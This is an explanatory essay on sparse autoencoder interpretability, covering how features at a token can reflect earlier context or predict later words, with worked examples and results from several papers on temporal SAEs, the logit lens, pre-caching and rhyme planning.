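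In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained SAEs that learn how long each feature should last. Some of the longest-lasting features they list for Pythia-160M, a small open research model, are for weather and climate, high-performance cars, and cancer research on whole populations. If the cancer research feature were active at a researcher's name in a cancer study, it would look as if the researcher had cancer.

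### How much of a vector earlier tokens explain

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how much a token's vector has in common with the vectors before it. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code. For the vector $x_t$ at position $t$, they took the vectors of the previous $w$ tokens and found the weighted sum of them that comes closest to $x_t$. They then compared the variance of these sums, $c_{t,w}$, with the variance of the original vectors across many texts, adding up over the dimensions $d$:

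$$\text{explained}(t, w) = \frac{\sum_d \mathrm{var}(c_{t,w,d})}{\sum_d \mathrm{var}(x_{t,d})}$$

With 500 earlier tokens, this share reached up to 80%.

Five hundred vectors can span 500 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, so they would explain about 22% of a vector pointing in a random direction. The 80% figure is far higher, which suggests that much of the vector at a name is not specific to that name. However, the method uses $x_t$ itself to choose the weights, so the figure measures overlap, not predictive accuracy. The overlap also doesn't prove that attention copied anything, because two occurrences of the same word have similar vectors anyway.

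Lubana and colleagues also found that the vectors spread over more directions as a text goes on. They took vectors from the same position in many different texts, scaled each to length one, and computed the average squared dot product between pairs. The inverse of this average estimates the number of directions in use:

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\text{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(x_t^{(i)} \cdot x_t^{(j)})^2}$$

The estimate equals $k$ if the vectors are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. It increased steadily with position, but stayed almost constant when the researchers shuffled the order of the vectors within each text.

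They conclude that it takes more concepts to describe later tokens. That is plausible, but the measure compares different texts with one another, so it would also increase if every vector kept the same number of concepts while the texts grew less alike.

### SAE training treats tokens as unrelated

An ordinary SAE makes no use of this shared context. Lubana and colleagues prove a version of this by treating SAE training as a problem in probability. On this view, the sparsity penalty expresses a prior, a belief about which feature activations are likely before seeing any data. The total penalty is a sum over tokens, and a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities:

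$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the set of feature activations at position $t$, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. Under this prior, the activations at different positions are independent, so knowing that one token is in the middle of an English paragraph gives no information about the next token. The factors are also identical, so the expected number of active features is the same at the fifth token as at the five-hundredth. The proof also covers SAEs that use a fixed number of active features instead of a penalty.

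This result concerns the training objective. The learned features can still be similar at neighbouring tokens, because the encoder receives similar vectors there. But an active topic feature counts against sparsity as much at the hundredth token as at the first, even if the topic has not changed.

A second result concerns SAEs that allow few active features. A set of $K$ active features can reproduce variation in at most $K$ directions. If the vectors around some point vary in more than $K$ directions, no single set can rebuild them all accurately, so an accurate SAE must use different sets for nearly identical vectors. Lubana and colleagues suggest that accumulating context makes this more likely.

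The SAEs that Luo and colleagues trained have 16,384 features, of which about 20 are active per token. Those 20 have to cover the word itself, its neighbours and all the information the model has drawn from the passage. "Biography" can therefore be active at "Bob" but not at "lives" even when the two vectors hardly differ in how biographical they are. Looking only at the five strongest features narrows the selection further. Checking the neighbouring tokens helps. If "biography" is also active at "lives" and at the full stop, it very likely describes the passage, but it may do so even if it is active only at "Bob".

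### Spurious localization

A feature that describes a whole passage, such as its topic, might be active at only some of the passage's tokens. The topic is the same throughout, but training penalizes the feature's activity separately at each token. The feature is active where it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty, and it is zero elsewhere. This produces spurious localization, a pattern of activity that seems to link the topic to particular words.

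Suppose the direction of the "biography" feature is present with strength 1.2 at both "Bob" and "lives". At "lives", another active feature, for verbs about residence, points partly the same way and already supplies 0.3 of it. The biography feature then has $r = 1.2$ left to reconstruct at "Bob" and $r = 0.9$ at "lives". An activation of $a$ reduces the squared error from $r^2$ to $(r-a)^2$ and costs $\lambda a$. With $\lambda = 2$ and $a = 0.2$, the comparison is:

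| Position | Left to reconstruct | Reconstruction gain | Penalty | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob" | 1.2 | 1.44 − 1.00 = 0.44 | 0.40 | active |
| "lives" | 0.9 | 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32 | 0.40 | zero |

No other activation would help at "lives", because the gain there, $1.8a - a^2$, is always less than the penalty of $2a$. In general, the feature is worth activating only if $r$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, which is 1 here.

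The text is equally biographical at "Bob" and "lives", but a reader would find "biography" only at "Bob" and might well conclude that the model knows something about him. The difference comes entirely from the residence feature at "lives".

A real encoder applies fixed weights in a single pass rather than computing this sum for each token, and training adjusts those weights so that the trade-off is good on average. SAEs that limit the number of active features have no such penalty, but a topic feature can still drop out at a word where many other features activate more strongly.

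### What the measurements support

The argument shows that spurious localization can happen, but not how often. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, observe that features for concepts commonly activate at scattered positions, but they give no count. Scattered activity could also occur because the model itself stores more context at some tokens. The paper cites earlier work that found summary information about a sentence in the vector at its full stop.

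Luo and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They trained two kinds of ordinary SAE on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and asked what happens to a feature's direction after the feature has been active. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the amount of feature $j$'s direction in the vector at position $t$, and $f_j^{(t)}$ the feature's activation there. Their measure of persistence after $\tau$ more tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{E\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - E\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{E\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - E\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

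A value of 1 means the direction is still as strong as when the feature was active, and 0 means it has returned to its average.

In ordinary documents, typical persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. In a control text made of sentences from different documents, it reached about zero much earlier. Power laws fitted to the two declines have exponents of about 0.32 for real documents and about 0.9 for the control. On these curves, persistence falls about fourfold between 1 and 100 tokens in a real document and about sixtyfold in the control.

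So a feature's direction persists at tokens after the one that activated the feature, as the argument requires. But the measure averages over all later tokens, including those where the feature is active again, so it does not show how often the direction is strong while the feature is inactive.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether the SAE misses context that continues from earlier tokens. They added a feature's earlier activation, multiplied by a learned weight, to the SAE's reconstruction of a later token, which should reduce the error if the SAE had missed such context. Activations from the immediately preceding token reduced the error by only 0.40% in Gemma and 0.61% to 0.89% in Pythia, and activations from unrelated documents didn't reduce it at all. The feature lists therefore omit some context, but one fixed weight per feature is a crude way to recover it and may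 underestimate the amount.

They also checked which words activate the features of their own SAEs. Short-lived features were active more often than expected at nouns, and long-lived ones at punctuation and conjunctions. This weakly supports the bound reading, because names are nouns, but the results do not show why the pattern occurs. Context features may be active at full stops because the model stores context there, or because a full stop has little content of its own to compete with them.

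### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, a three-step method that splits each vector into a part that is predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new.

First, an attention layer, which belongs to the interpretability tool and not to the language model, compares the current vector with the earlier ones. It combines the earlier ones into a set of activations $z_{p,t}$, the predictable code. Next, the method rebuilds a vector from this code with the dictionary $D$ and subtracts it from $x_t$. Finally, an ordinary sparse encoder $\sigma$ describes what is left:

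$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\big)$$

Training minimizes the error of the two parts together, but the sparsity penalty applies only to the new part:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\big\|^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t})$$

A topic that continues can therefore stay in the predictable part at no cost, which removes the incentive behind spurious localization.

Trained on a billion vectors from Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73% to 79% of the variance in stories, web text and code, about the same as the best ordinary SAE. The predictable part made up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length, while the new part explained most of the variance from token to token.

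The predictable code also follows slow changes in the model's vectors along a text more closely than the new code does. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictable code scored 0.75 against these changes, the new code 0.19, and ordinary SAEs 0.35 to 0.37. In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens came from the same event. In chats, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's.

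One experiment tested whether the model uses this information. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words, from which it learned which words can follow which. They then replaced the code at the last token with the code of another word on the grid. With the predictable code, this changed the model's predictions to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine words, whereas it never did with ordinary SAE codes. The effect was modest, but it shows that at least some of the information in the predictable code affects the output.

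The method's two parts compete during training, and in Llama the new part sometimes dominated until the researchers changed how the method selects features. The method also worked poorly in a deep layer of Llama. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that it still treats the new parts at different positions as independent, which may not be true either.

It's also large. Luo and colleagues count about 1.07 billion parameters in its attention layer for a dictionary of 16,384 features, compared with about 75 million in an ordinary SAE of that size for Gemma-2-2B. When they trained it themselves on half as many tokens, it explained 62% of the variance in Gemma's activations, against 73% for an ordinary SAE. The shorter training may explain some of the difference from the original result.

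The predictable code is not sparse, which is its main drawback for someone who wants a list of labels. Luo and colleagues' version for Gemma had about 3,700 active features per token on average. Lubana and colleagues point out that these codes have a simple structure, varying in only 20 to 30 effective directions, but a list of individual features does not reveal it.

### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the list sparse and change what training rewards. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content, such as topic, and leave the other 80% for details of the current token. The loss has three terms:

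$$\mathcal{L} = \|x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}}\|^2 + \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

The first term trains the high-level features to reconstruct the vector on their own. The second trains all the features to reconstruct it together, so the low-level features fill in what the high-level ones miss. The third rewards high-level features for staying steady from one token to the next.

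To compute the third term, the method takes a pair of adjacent tokens from each of many texts. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level activations at the current token of pair $i$, and $s$ the cosine similarity between two sets of activations. One half of the term is the average over $i$ of

$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and the other half makes the same comparison starting from the previous token. The loss is low when a token resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles tokens from other texts. With two texts, similarities of 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other one give a loss of 0.37, while equal similarities give 0.69. The comparison with other texts matters because features could otherwise be perfectly steady by never changing at all.

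The high-level features became steadier. Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest jump in each active feature between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the model's own vector. In Gemma-2-2B, this averaged 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for the corresponding group in a Matryoshka SAE, which also learns general features in a smaller inner dictionary but isn't rewarded for steadiness. Reconstruction was almost as good, explaining 75% of the variance compared with 76% for the best ordinary SAE. Simple classifiers could also identify the subject of an exam question more accurately from these features. In Pythia, replacing the third term with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens lowered the classifiers' scores by 0.07 for identifying the subject and by 0.10 for identifying which question a token came from.

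If a "biography" feature stays active across "lives", the full stop and "Bob", a reader can more easily see that it describes the passage rather than Bob. But the loss rewards features for staying active across neighbouring tokens whether or not the model's own information is that steady, so training could also spread a feature that does concern Bob over the words around his name.

Bhalla and colleagues also joined four unrelated texts: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The strongest features mostly changed where one text ended and the next began, but some stayed active in later, unrelated texts. They suggest that the model retains the old context and that the SAE detects it. A feature active at a name in the *Animal Farm* article could therefore describe the biology question.

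Training on pairs of tokens requires more memory or smaller batches, and researchers have to fix the share of high-level features in advance. Luo and colleagues found that the high-level and low-level groups did not differ clearly in how long their directions persist. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) adds that a Temporal SAE's objective is still tied to individual tokens, because it learns to reproduce their vectors.

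### Context and ownership

Neither method identifies which entity a feature describes. For example, "Alice lives in Paris. Bob" and "Bob lives in Paris. Today Bob" both end in "Bob", but Paris is Alice's city in the first and Bob's in the second. Earlier tokens mention Paris in both texts, so Temporal Feature Analysis should place Paris in the predictable part at the final "Bob" each time. A Temporal SAE could likewise have a steady "Paris" feature through both texts.

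The separation is still useful because a feature in the new part at "Bob" is more likely to be a fact about him than one in the predictable part, which the earlier text accounts for. But this test can reject true facts. When "Michael Jordan" appears in a text about cooking, a "basketball" feature would be new, and it would probably come from what the model knows about him. In a report on a basketball game, the same feature would be just as true of him but predictable from the context. To find where attention got the information, researchers need other tools, such as SAEs trained on the output of attention layers.

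Luo and colleagues' own method makes the carrying forward of context explicit. Each feature has a running state $m_t$, which mixes its value at the previous token with the feature's new activation $a_t$:

$$m_t = \rho\, m_{t-1} + (1 - \rho)\, a_t$$

The SAE learns a separate rate of persistence, $\rho$, for each feature, from near zero for features that follow the current token to near one for features that last for many tokens. In one test, the states of the slowest features still helped to detect a malicious instruction 350 tokens after it had ended. This is useful for monitoring, but if those features are taken to describe the current token's entity, an innocent word 350 tokens later would seem malicious. The new activations $a_t$ are a safer guide to the current token, although they too can reflect context that the model has carried forward.

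Der and colleagues avoid the problem of location by averaging the model's vectors over a whole conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages. Another language model judged that the averaged features described a turn more completely in 87.9% of comparisons. But the averaged features were less useful for identifying the right turn among ten candidates, with 73.9% accuracy compared with 95.0% for the best list from an ordinary SAE, because averaging removes distinctive details. Since no averaged feature is tied to a name, nobody could mistake the topic of the turn for a fact about the person named there. However, like any unordered list of features, a list of averaged features does not show which person lives in which city.

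## Features that describe a token still to come

Some features describe the text that follows rather than the current token or anything before it. For example, a city feature at the last "in" of "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in" clearly relates to the next word rather than to "in" itself. Such features are easier to misread at a name, because a feature for a likely next word can look like a description of the person.

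### How a prediction gets into the vector

A language model makes its prediction from the same vector that represents the current token. After the last layer, it normalises the vector $h_t$ at position $t$ and compares it with an output vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Leaving out the normalisation, the score of each possible next token is

$$\text{logit}(v) = u_v \cdot h_t$$

and a higher logit means a higher probability. By the last layer, the vector at "in" therefore has to point towards "Rome", "London" or whatever else is likely to follow, and an SAE trained on a late layer will probably learn features for this information.

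Replacing $h_t$ with the SAE's sum of features shows how much each one contributes:

$$\text{logit}(v) \approx u_v \cdot b_d + \sum_i f_i\,(u_v \cdot d_i)$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the output vector for "Rome" and 0.3 with the one for "Paris". The feature adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" and 1.2 to that of "Paris", which multiplies the odds of "Rome" against "Paris" by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2.

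Researchers can compute these dot products for the whole vocabulary and list the tokens with the highest values. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which tokens a feature promotes without running the model on any text. The feature's activation scales all the values equally, so it doesn't change the order of the list. The list is less reliable for features in early layers because it leaves out what later layers do.

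### Predicting by repetition

Many features predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text, a pattern known as induction. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found hundreds of these features by training SAEs on the output of attention layers instead of the residual stream (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). One such feature is active at "black" when "blackboard" appeared earlier in the text, and it makes "board" more likely as the next token.

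To test this feature's specificity in a two-layer model, they wrote a rule that checks whether the current token came directly before "board" earlier in the text, then compared the rule's results with the feature's activations. When the feature was more than weakly active, the current token nearly always met this condition. Some of the weakest activations were false positives.

They also looked for the opposite error, where the pattern is present but the feature is inactive. They found 68 cases in a million tokens and read all of them. "Board" was not a sensible prediction in these texts, often because they contained stronger evidence of the same kind for another token.

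Though few, these 68 cases help show whether the feature represents a fact about the past (this token once preceded "board") or a prediction ("board" comes next). The two nearly always coincide. In these cases the fact was true but the prediction was not warranted, and the feature was off, which suggests that it represents the prediction.

An induction feature at a name could easily mislead an interpreter. If an article discusses Bob Dylan and then turns to Bob Marley, a feature that predicts "Dylan" by induction may well be active at the second "Bob", since nothing in the article has yet ruled Dylan out. An interpreter who uses the bound reading, and so takes the feature to describe the entity at that token, would wrongly conclude that this Bob is Dylan.

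Kissane and colleagues also describe a feature that is active after "aged 16 to" and promotes "17", and another that is active inside questions and promotes the question mark. The second is both a context feature and an output feature, because it marks the sentence as a question and promotes the token that ends it.

### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how much a feature describes the current token and how much it drives the next one. They call features that do the first input features and features that do the second output features. Both scores start from the feature's top 20 tokens under the logit lens, a list they call $\ell$.

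For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and pick the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are on the list:

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T \mid t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature, adding ten times the activation of the strongest feature present. They then find the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

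$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

One feature in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model has five forms of "hair" at the top of its list. Suppose amplifying it makes "hair" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.81. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the rank changes almost nothing:

$$P_{\text{amplified}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{256{,}000}\right) \times 0.81 \approx 0.81$$

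Without amplification, "hair" has almost no chance of following "In my experience,", so the output score is also about 0.81 (Arad and colleagues report 0.808). The feature's input score is 0, which means that the token that activated it most was not on the list in any of the sentences. The feature is presumably most active on words that often come before "hair", such as "blonde". If an interpreter finds "hair" in the list at another word, it is a prediction of a token still to come.

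By contrast, a feature in layer 8 represents the current word, and later layers compute what usually follows. Its top tokens are spellings of "primary", its input score is 0.822 and its output score is 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low, and few features in any layer scored high on both. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that features for single tokens concentrate in the earliest layers (0 to 4 in the Gemma models).

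The layer is therefore useful evidence about what a label refers to. A "Paris" feature from an early layer probably responds to the word "Paris", while one from a late layer may well indicate that "Paris" is a likely next token. But the scores can't settle individual cases. Both scores depend on the logit lens, so a middle-layer feature that works mainly through later layers could score low on both. The feature is also amplified far beyond anything in normal use, so a high output score may overstate its usual effect on the output.

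### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

A feature may have two sides, the texts that activate it and the output it promotes, and a label drawn only from the activating texts will miss the second. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly in text about business and financial competition. The usual method would label it with that topic, but amplifying the feature promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest that the feature predicts phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". If it were active at a company's name, neither "competition" nor "war" would describe the company.

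They compared three ways of labelling features, each of which ends with a language model summarising evidence. The usual method supplies the texts that activate the feature most. The second supplies the feature's top and bottom tokens under the logit lens. The third amplifies the feature on random prompts and supplies the tokens whose logits change most.

Each label then had to pass two tests. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers generated texts while amplifying the feature and did the same with two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

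The usual labels did better on the input test, while labels from the logit lens and amplification did better on the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30%. For neurons in a Llama 3.1 chat model, 85.6% of the usual labels passed the input test, compared with 71.2% for the logit lens and 74% for amplification. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, 49.2% of the usual labels passed the output test, compared with 56.5% for the logit lens and 54.9% for amplification. Combining the sources of evidence gave the best results overall.

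The 49.2% is above the 33% expected from guessing, so a label based on activating texts carries some information about what the feature makes the model write. But for about half of the features, the judge could not use the label to recognise the feature's effect. An interpreter who sees "Paris" in a list of labels should therefore find out whether the label is based on where the feature is active or on what it promotes.

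### Following a feature through later layers

The logit lens shows only a feature's direct effect on the output. The feature also affects the output indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) includes these indirect effects.

They use a Jacobian matrix $J_m$ for each attention part or MLP $m$, which gives the change in its output for a small change in its input. Each part adds its output to the residual stream, so a small change $d$ leaves the part as $d + J_m d$, or $(I + J_m)\,d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a feature in layer $l$, they multiply these factors over all the later parts and then project onto the vocabulary:

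$$s_{\text{output}} = U^\top \Big[\prod_{m > l} (I + J_m)\Big]\, d_i$$

The columns of $U$ are the output vectors $u_v$. If every $J_m$ were zero, this would be the logit lens.

A second version runs backwards. It starts from the feature's encoder direction $w_i$, which determines what activates the feature, and goes through the earlier layers to the input:

$$s_{\text{input}}^\top = w_i^\top \Big[\prod_{m \le l} (I + J_m)\Big]\, \hat{E}$$

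Each column of $\hat{E}$ represents replacing the current token with another one, so the tokens that would increase the feature's activation most score highest.

Lee and colleagues tested the top 25 tokens from each version in two ways. First, they measured the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among the 25. Second, they amplified the feature, took the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's predictions, and measured the share that were also among the method's top 25. The table compares Query Lens with the better of two versions of the logit lens.

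| Model | Activating tokens, logit lens | Activating tokens, Query Lens | Promoted tokens, logit lens | Promoted tokens, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 2.1% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 3.6% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens is much better at finding the activating tokens. Its advantage for promoted tokens is smaller, and in the two largest models the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Even the best figure for promoted tokens is low, so a list of them gives only a rough idea of a feature's effect.

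Query Lens makes some features readable that are unreadable with the logit lens. For a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the logit lens gives fragments such as "resil" and "stru", while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "zoo". For a feature in Gemma-3-1B, the logit lens gives word pieces from several languages, while Query Lens gives "Rhonda", "Pablo", "Rita" and other first names. The Gemma feature makes a first name more likely as the next word, so it can be active at a token that is not a name.

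The two versions also give a rough check on how much the tokens that activate a feature overlap with the tokens it promotes. In all four models, the tokens from the input version accounted for less than 2% of the promoted tokens. But in GPT-2 Small, the output version found 26.4% of the activating tokens, so features sometimes promote the same tokens that activate them.

### Information stored for later positions

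A feature can also affect predictions further ahead. The formulas above follow a single vector through the layers, but later positions can also read that vector through attention. Training adds up the prediction errors at all positions, so it rewards a model for computing something at one position that helps only at a later one. Researchers call this pre-caching. At "Bob", for example, the next word may be a verb that gives no hint of gender, but working out that Bob is probably male will help the model predict a later "he" or "his".

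Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish pre-caching from two other reasons why a feature develops. One is that the feature helps to predict the next token. The other is circuit sharing. A model applies the same weights at every position, so weights that compute a useful feature at some positions may also compute it at others where it has no use. A feature at "Bob" may therefore have no purpose there.

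To measure how much pre-caching matters, researchers trained small models on children's stories with and without it. They prevented pre-caching by blocking the training signal that passes from later predictions to earlier positions through attention. Without it, the average loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, a large difference. Simple classifiers could read parts of speech from both groups' vectors about equally well, so basic syntax seems not to need pre-caching.

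Rofin and colleagues then turned to Gemma-2-2B, which they could not retrain, and measured what happens when a feature is removed. They took texts in which an SAE feature from layer 15 was highly active, set the feature to zero at its strongest token $i$, and compared the model's predictions before and after. Let $d_j$ be the change in the prediction of token $j$, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Their measure for a feature with direction $w$ is

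$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.4 and the later ones by 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, the later changes total 0.2, so $Q$ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The text stays the same, so the removal can affect later predictions only through attention. The texts included ten tokens after the feature's position, and the researchers averaged the results over several texts for each feature. They dropped features whose removal had little effect anywhere, which left 14,565 of 16,384.

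| Group | $Q$ | Automatic label (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.002 | HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets |
| Lowest | 0.006 | French pronouns and their conjugations |
| Lowest | 0.011 | the article "An" |
| Typical | 0.227 | events or gatherings |
| Typical | 0.663 | poverty and marginalized communities |
| Highest | 756.9 | colons or punctuation marks |
| Highest | 1,853.5 | software licences and permissions |
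| Highest | 13,710.8 | class and method definitions in code |

The very high values mean that removing the feature barely changed the next prediction. If the later changes add up to 0.5, a $Q$ of 13,710.8 implies a change of less than 0.00004 in the next prediction. Both extremes contain many features related to code and text structure. This makes sense for the high values, because a program that opens a class definition has to continue and close it correctly many tokens later, whatever the next token is.

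Pre-caching could explain why some features at a name describe the person. This fits well with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that facts about famous people are present at the last token of a name, where later attention heads read them. But a high $Q$ doesn't show that a feature describes the person, because $Q$ measures when a feature has its effect, not what it describes. A feature for a property of the document, such as its licence terms or class definitions, could have a high $Q$ at any word.

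A high $Q$ also doesn't mean a feature describes a word further ahead. Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens beyond the next one from the vector at the current position, then checked how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the map used. For predictions up to five tokens ahead, features with higher $Q$ matched less well. They conclude that models can often predict further ahead because features that help predict the next token also help predict later ones.

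### Rhyme words before the line

Poems provide much more specific evidence that a model can represent a word many tokens early. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line compares the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the end of the line.

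These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but approximates the output of a model's MLPs instead of reconstructing a vector. The attribution graph suggested that features at "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, which activated features for the two candidate words, which promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

The researchers tested this by suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green", one token at a time. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. The words between the newline and the final word also changed. The "rabbit" features promoted comparisons, which helps explain the word "like" in the original line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features,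 the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit".

The "rabbit" feature is active at the newline, although the text so far mentions a man and a carrot but no rabbit. It is not a firm prediction of how the next line will end, because the "habit" feature is also active and the line can end in only one of the two words. The label doesn't show whether a feature describes the current word or a later one. The "green" feature, for example, is also active on the word "green" itself, even when misspelled, so a label based on activating texts would naturally be "green" in both cases. A newline and the colon before an assistant's reply are convenient places for information about later words because these tokens have little content of their own.

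Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The other poems may have involved no planning, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method that needs no feature dictionary. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. When the first line ended in "wing", this changed Gemma-2-9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

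Changing the last word of the first line worked in every model, but changing the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The newline result is the stronger evidence of a stored plan because a newline has no sound of its own. A change at "wing" may only make the model treat it as a word with a different sound, which the model could then look up at later positions to produce a rhyme.

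However, the earlier words in the second line also led towards the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the gap. In every model, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance. They found something similar in questions with a one-noun answer. For instance, steering a model at the question mark from "eye" towards "heart" also made it use "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

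*Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that information about a coming rhyme appears at the newline as models get larger, in all three model families it covers. But even when that information is strong, the model does not generally take its plan from the newline. A "rabbit" feature there may therefore describe the coming rhyme accurately without helping to produce it.

These results are compatible with those of Rofin and colleagues, who looked at average tendencies across thousands of features in ordinary text. A rhyme is an unusual case in which one word far ahead constrains the words before it.

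### When a prediction is also a fact

A defender of the bound reading could point out that a good prediction is often a true statement about the entity. In "Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in", a "Rome" feature at the last "in" promotes the next word and also gives Bob's city. The text states that city, and a capable model will usually retrieve it to complete the sentence. Even here, though, the reader learns from the sentence that the city is Bob's, since the feature is active at "in" and not at his name.

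The original example, "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in", gives no city for Bob, but the model still has to predict the next token. "Paris" is a natural candidate because "in" came directly before "Paris" a few tokens earlier, and this pattern activates induction features. A "Paris" feature at the last "in" could therefore accurately describe the model's prediction, even though the text only places Alice in Paris.

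The two readings also differ when a sentence denies something or calls for a different kind of word. After "Bob has never been to", the likely next word is a place that Bob has not visited. After "Bob, who lives in Rome, plays the", the next word is probably an instrument or a sport. Rome is still Bob's city, but it is an unlikely next word there.

A single answer can also involve both features that represent facts about an entity and features that predict the next word. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found features for Texas, the state Dallas is in, and others that promote the next word, "Austin", and don't describe Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so the model was using the state as a step toward the answer.

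A feature that promotes a token may not be predicting it in a given prompt. In the same study, the model completed `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. The features for adding 4 and 5 promote "9" by default, but here other features used the 9 as an intermediate result for the multiplication. The logit lens would correctly show that the addition features promote "9", even though the model answered 27.

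An interpreter can get a first indication of whether a feature predicts the next token by comparing the tokens it promotes with the model's actual predictions at that position. If "Paris" is among the likeliest next tokens after "Bob lives in", a feature that promotes "Paris" there is at least partly a prediction. Right after "Bob", a verb is much more likely, so a "Paris" feature probably isn't predicting the next word. It may instead reflect the model's associations with Bob, information that attention copied from Alice's sentence, or information stored for a later word.

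## Whose state a feature describes in a dialogue

A chat transcript has at least two speakers and often mentions other people. If an "anger" feature is active while an assistant answers a complaint, the anger could be the customer's, the assistant's, or that of a colleague the customer described.

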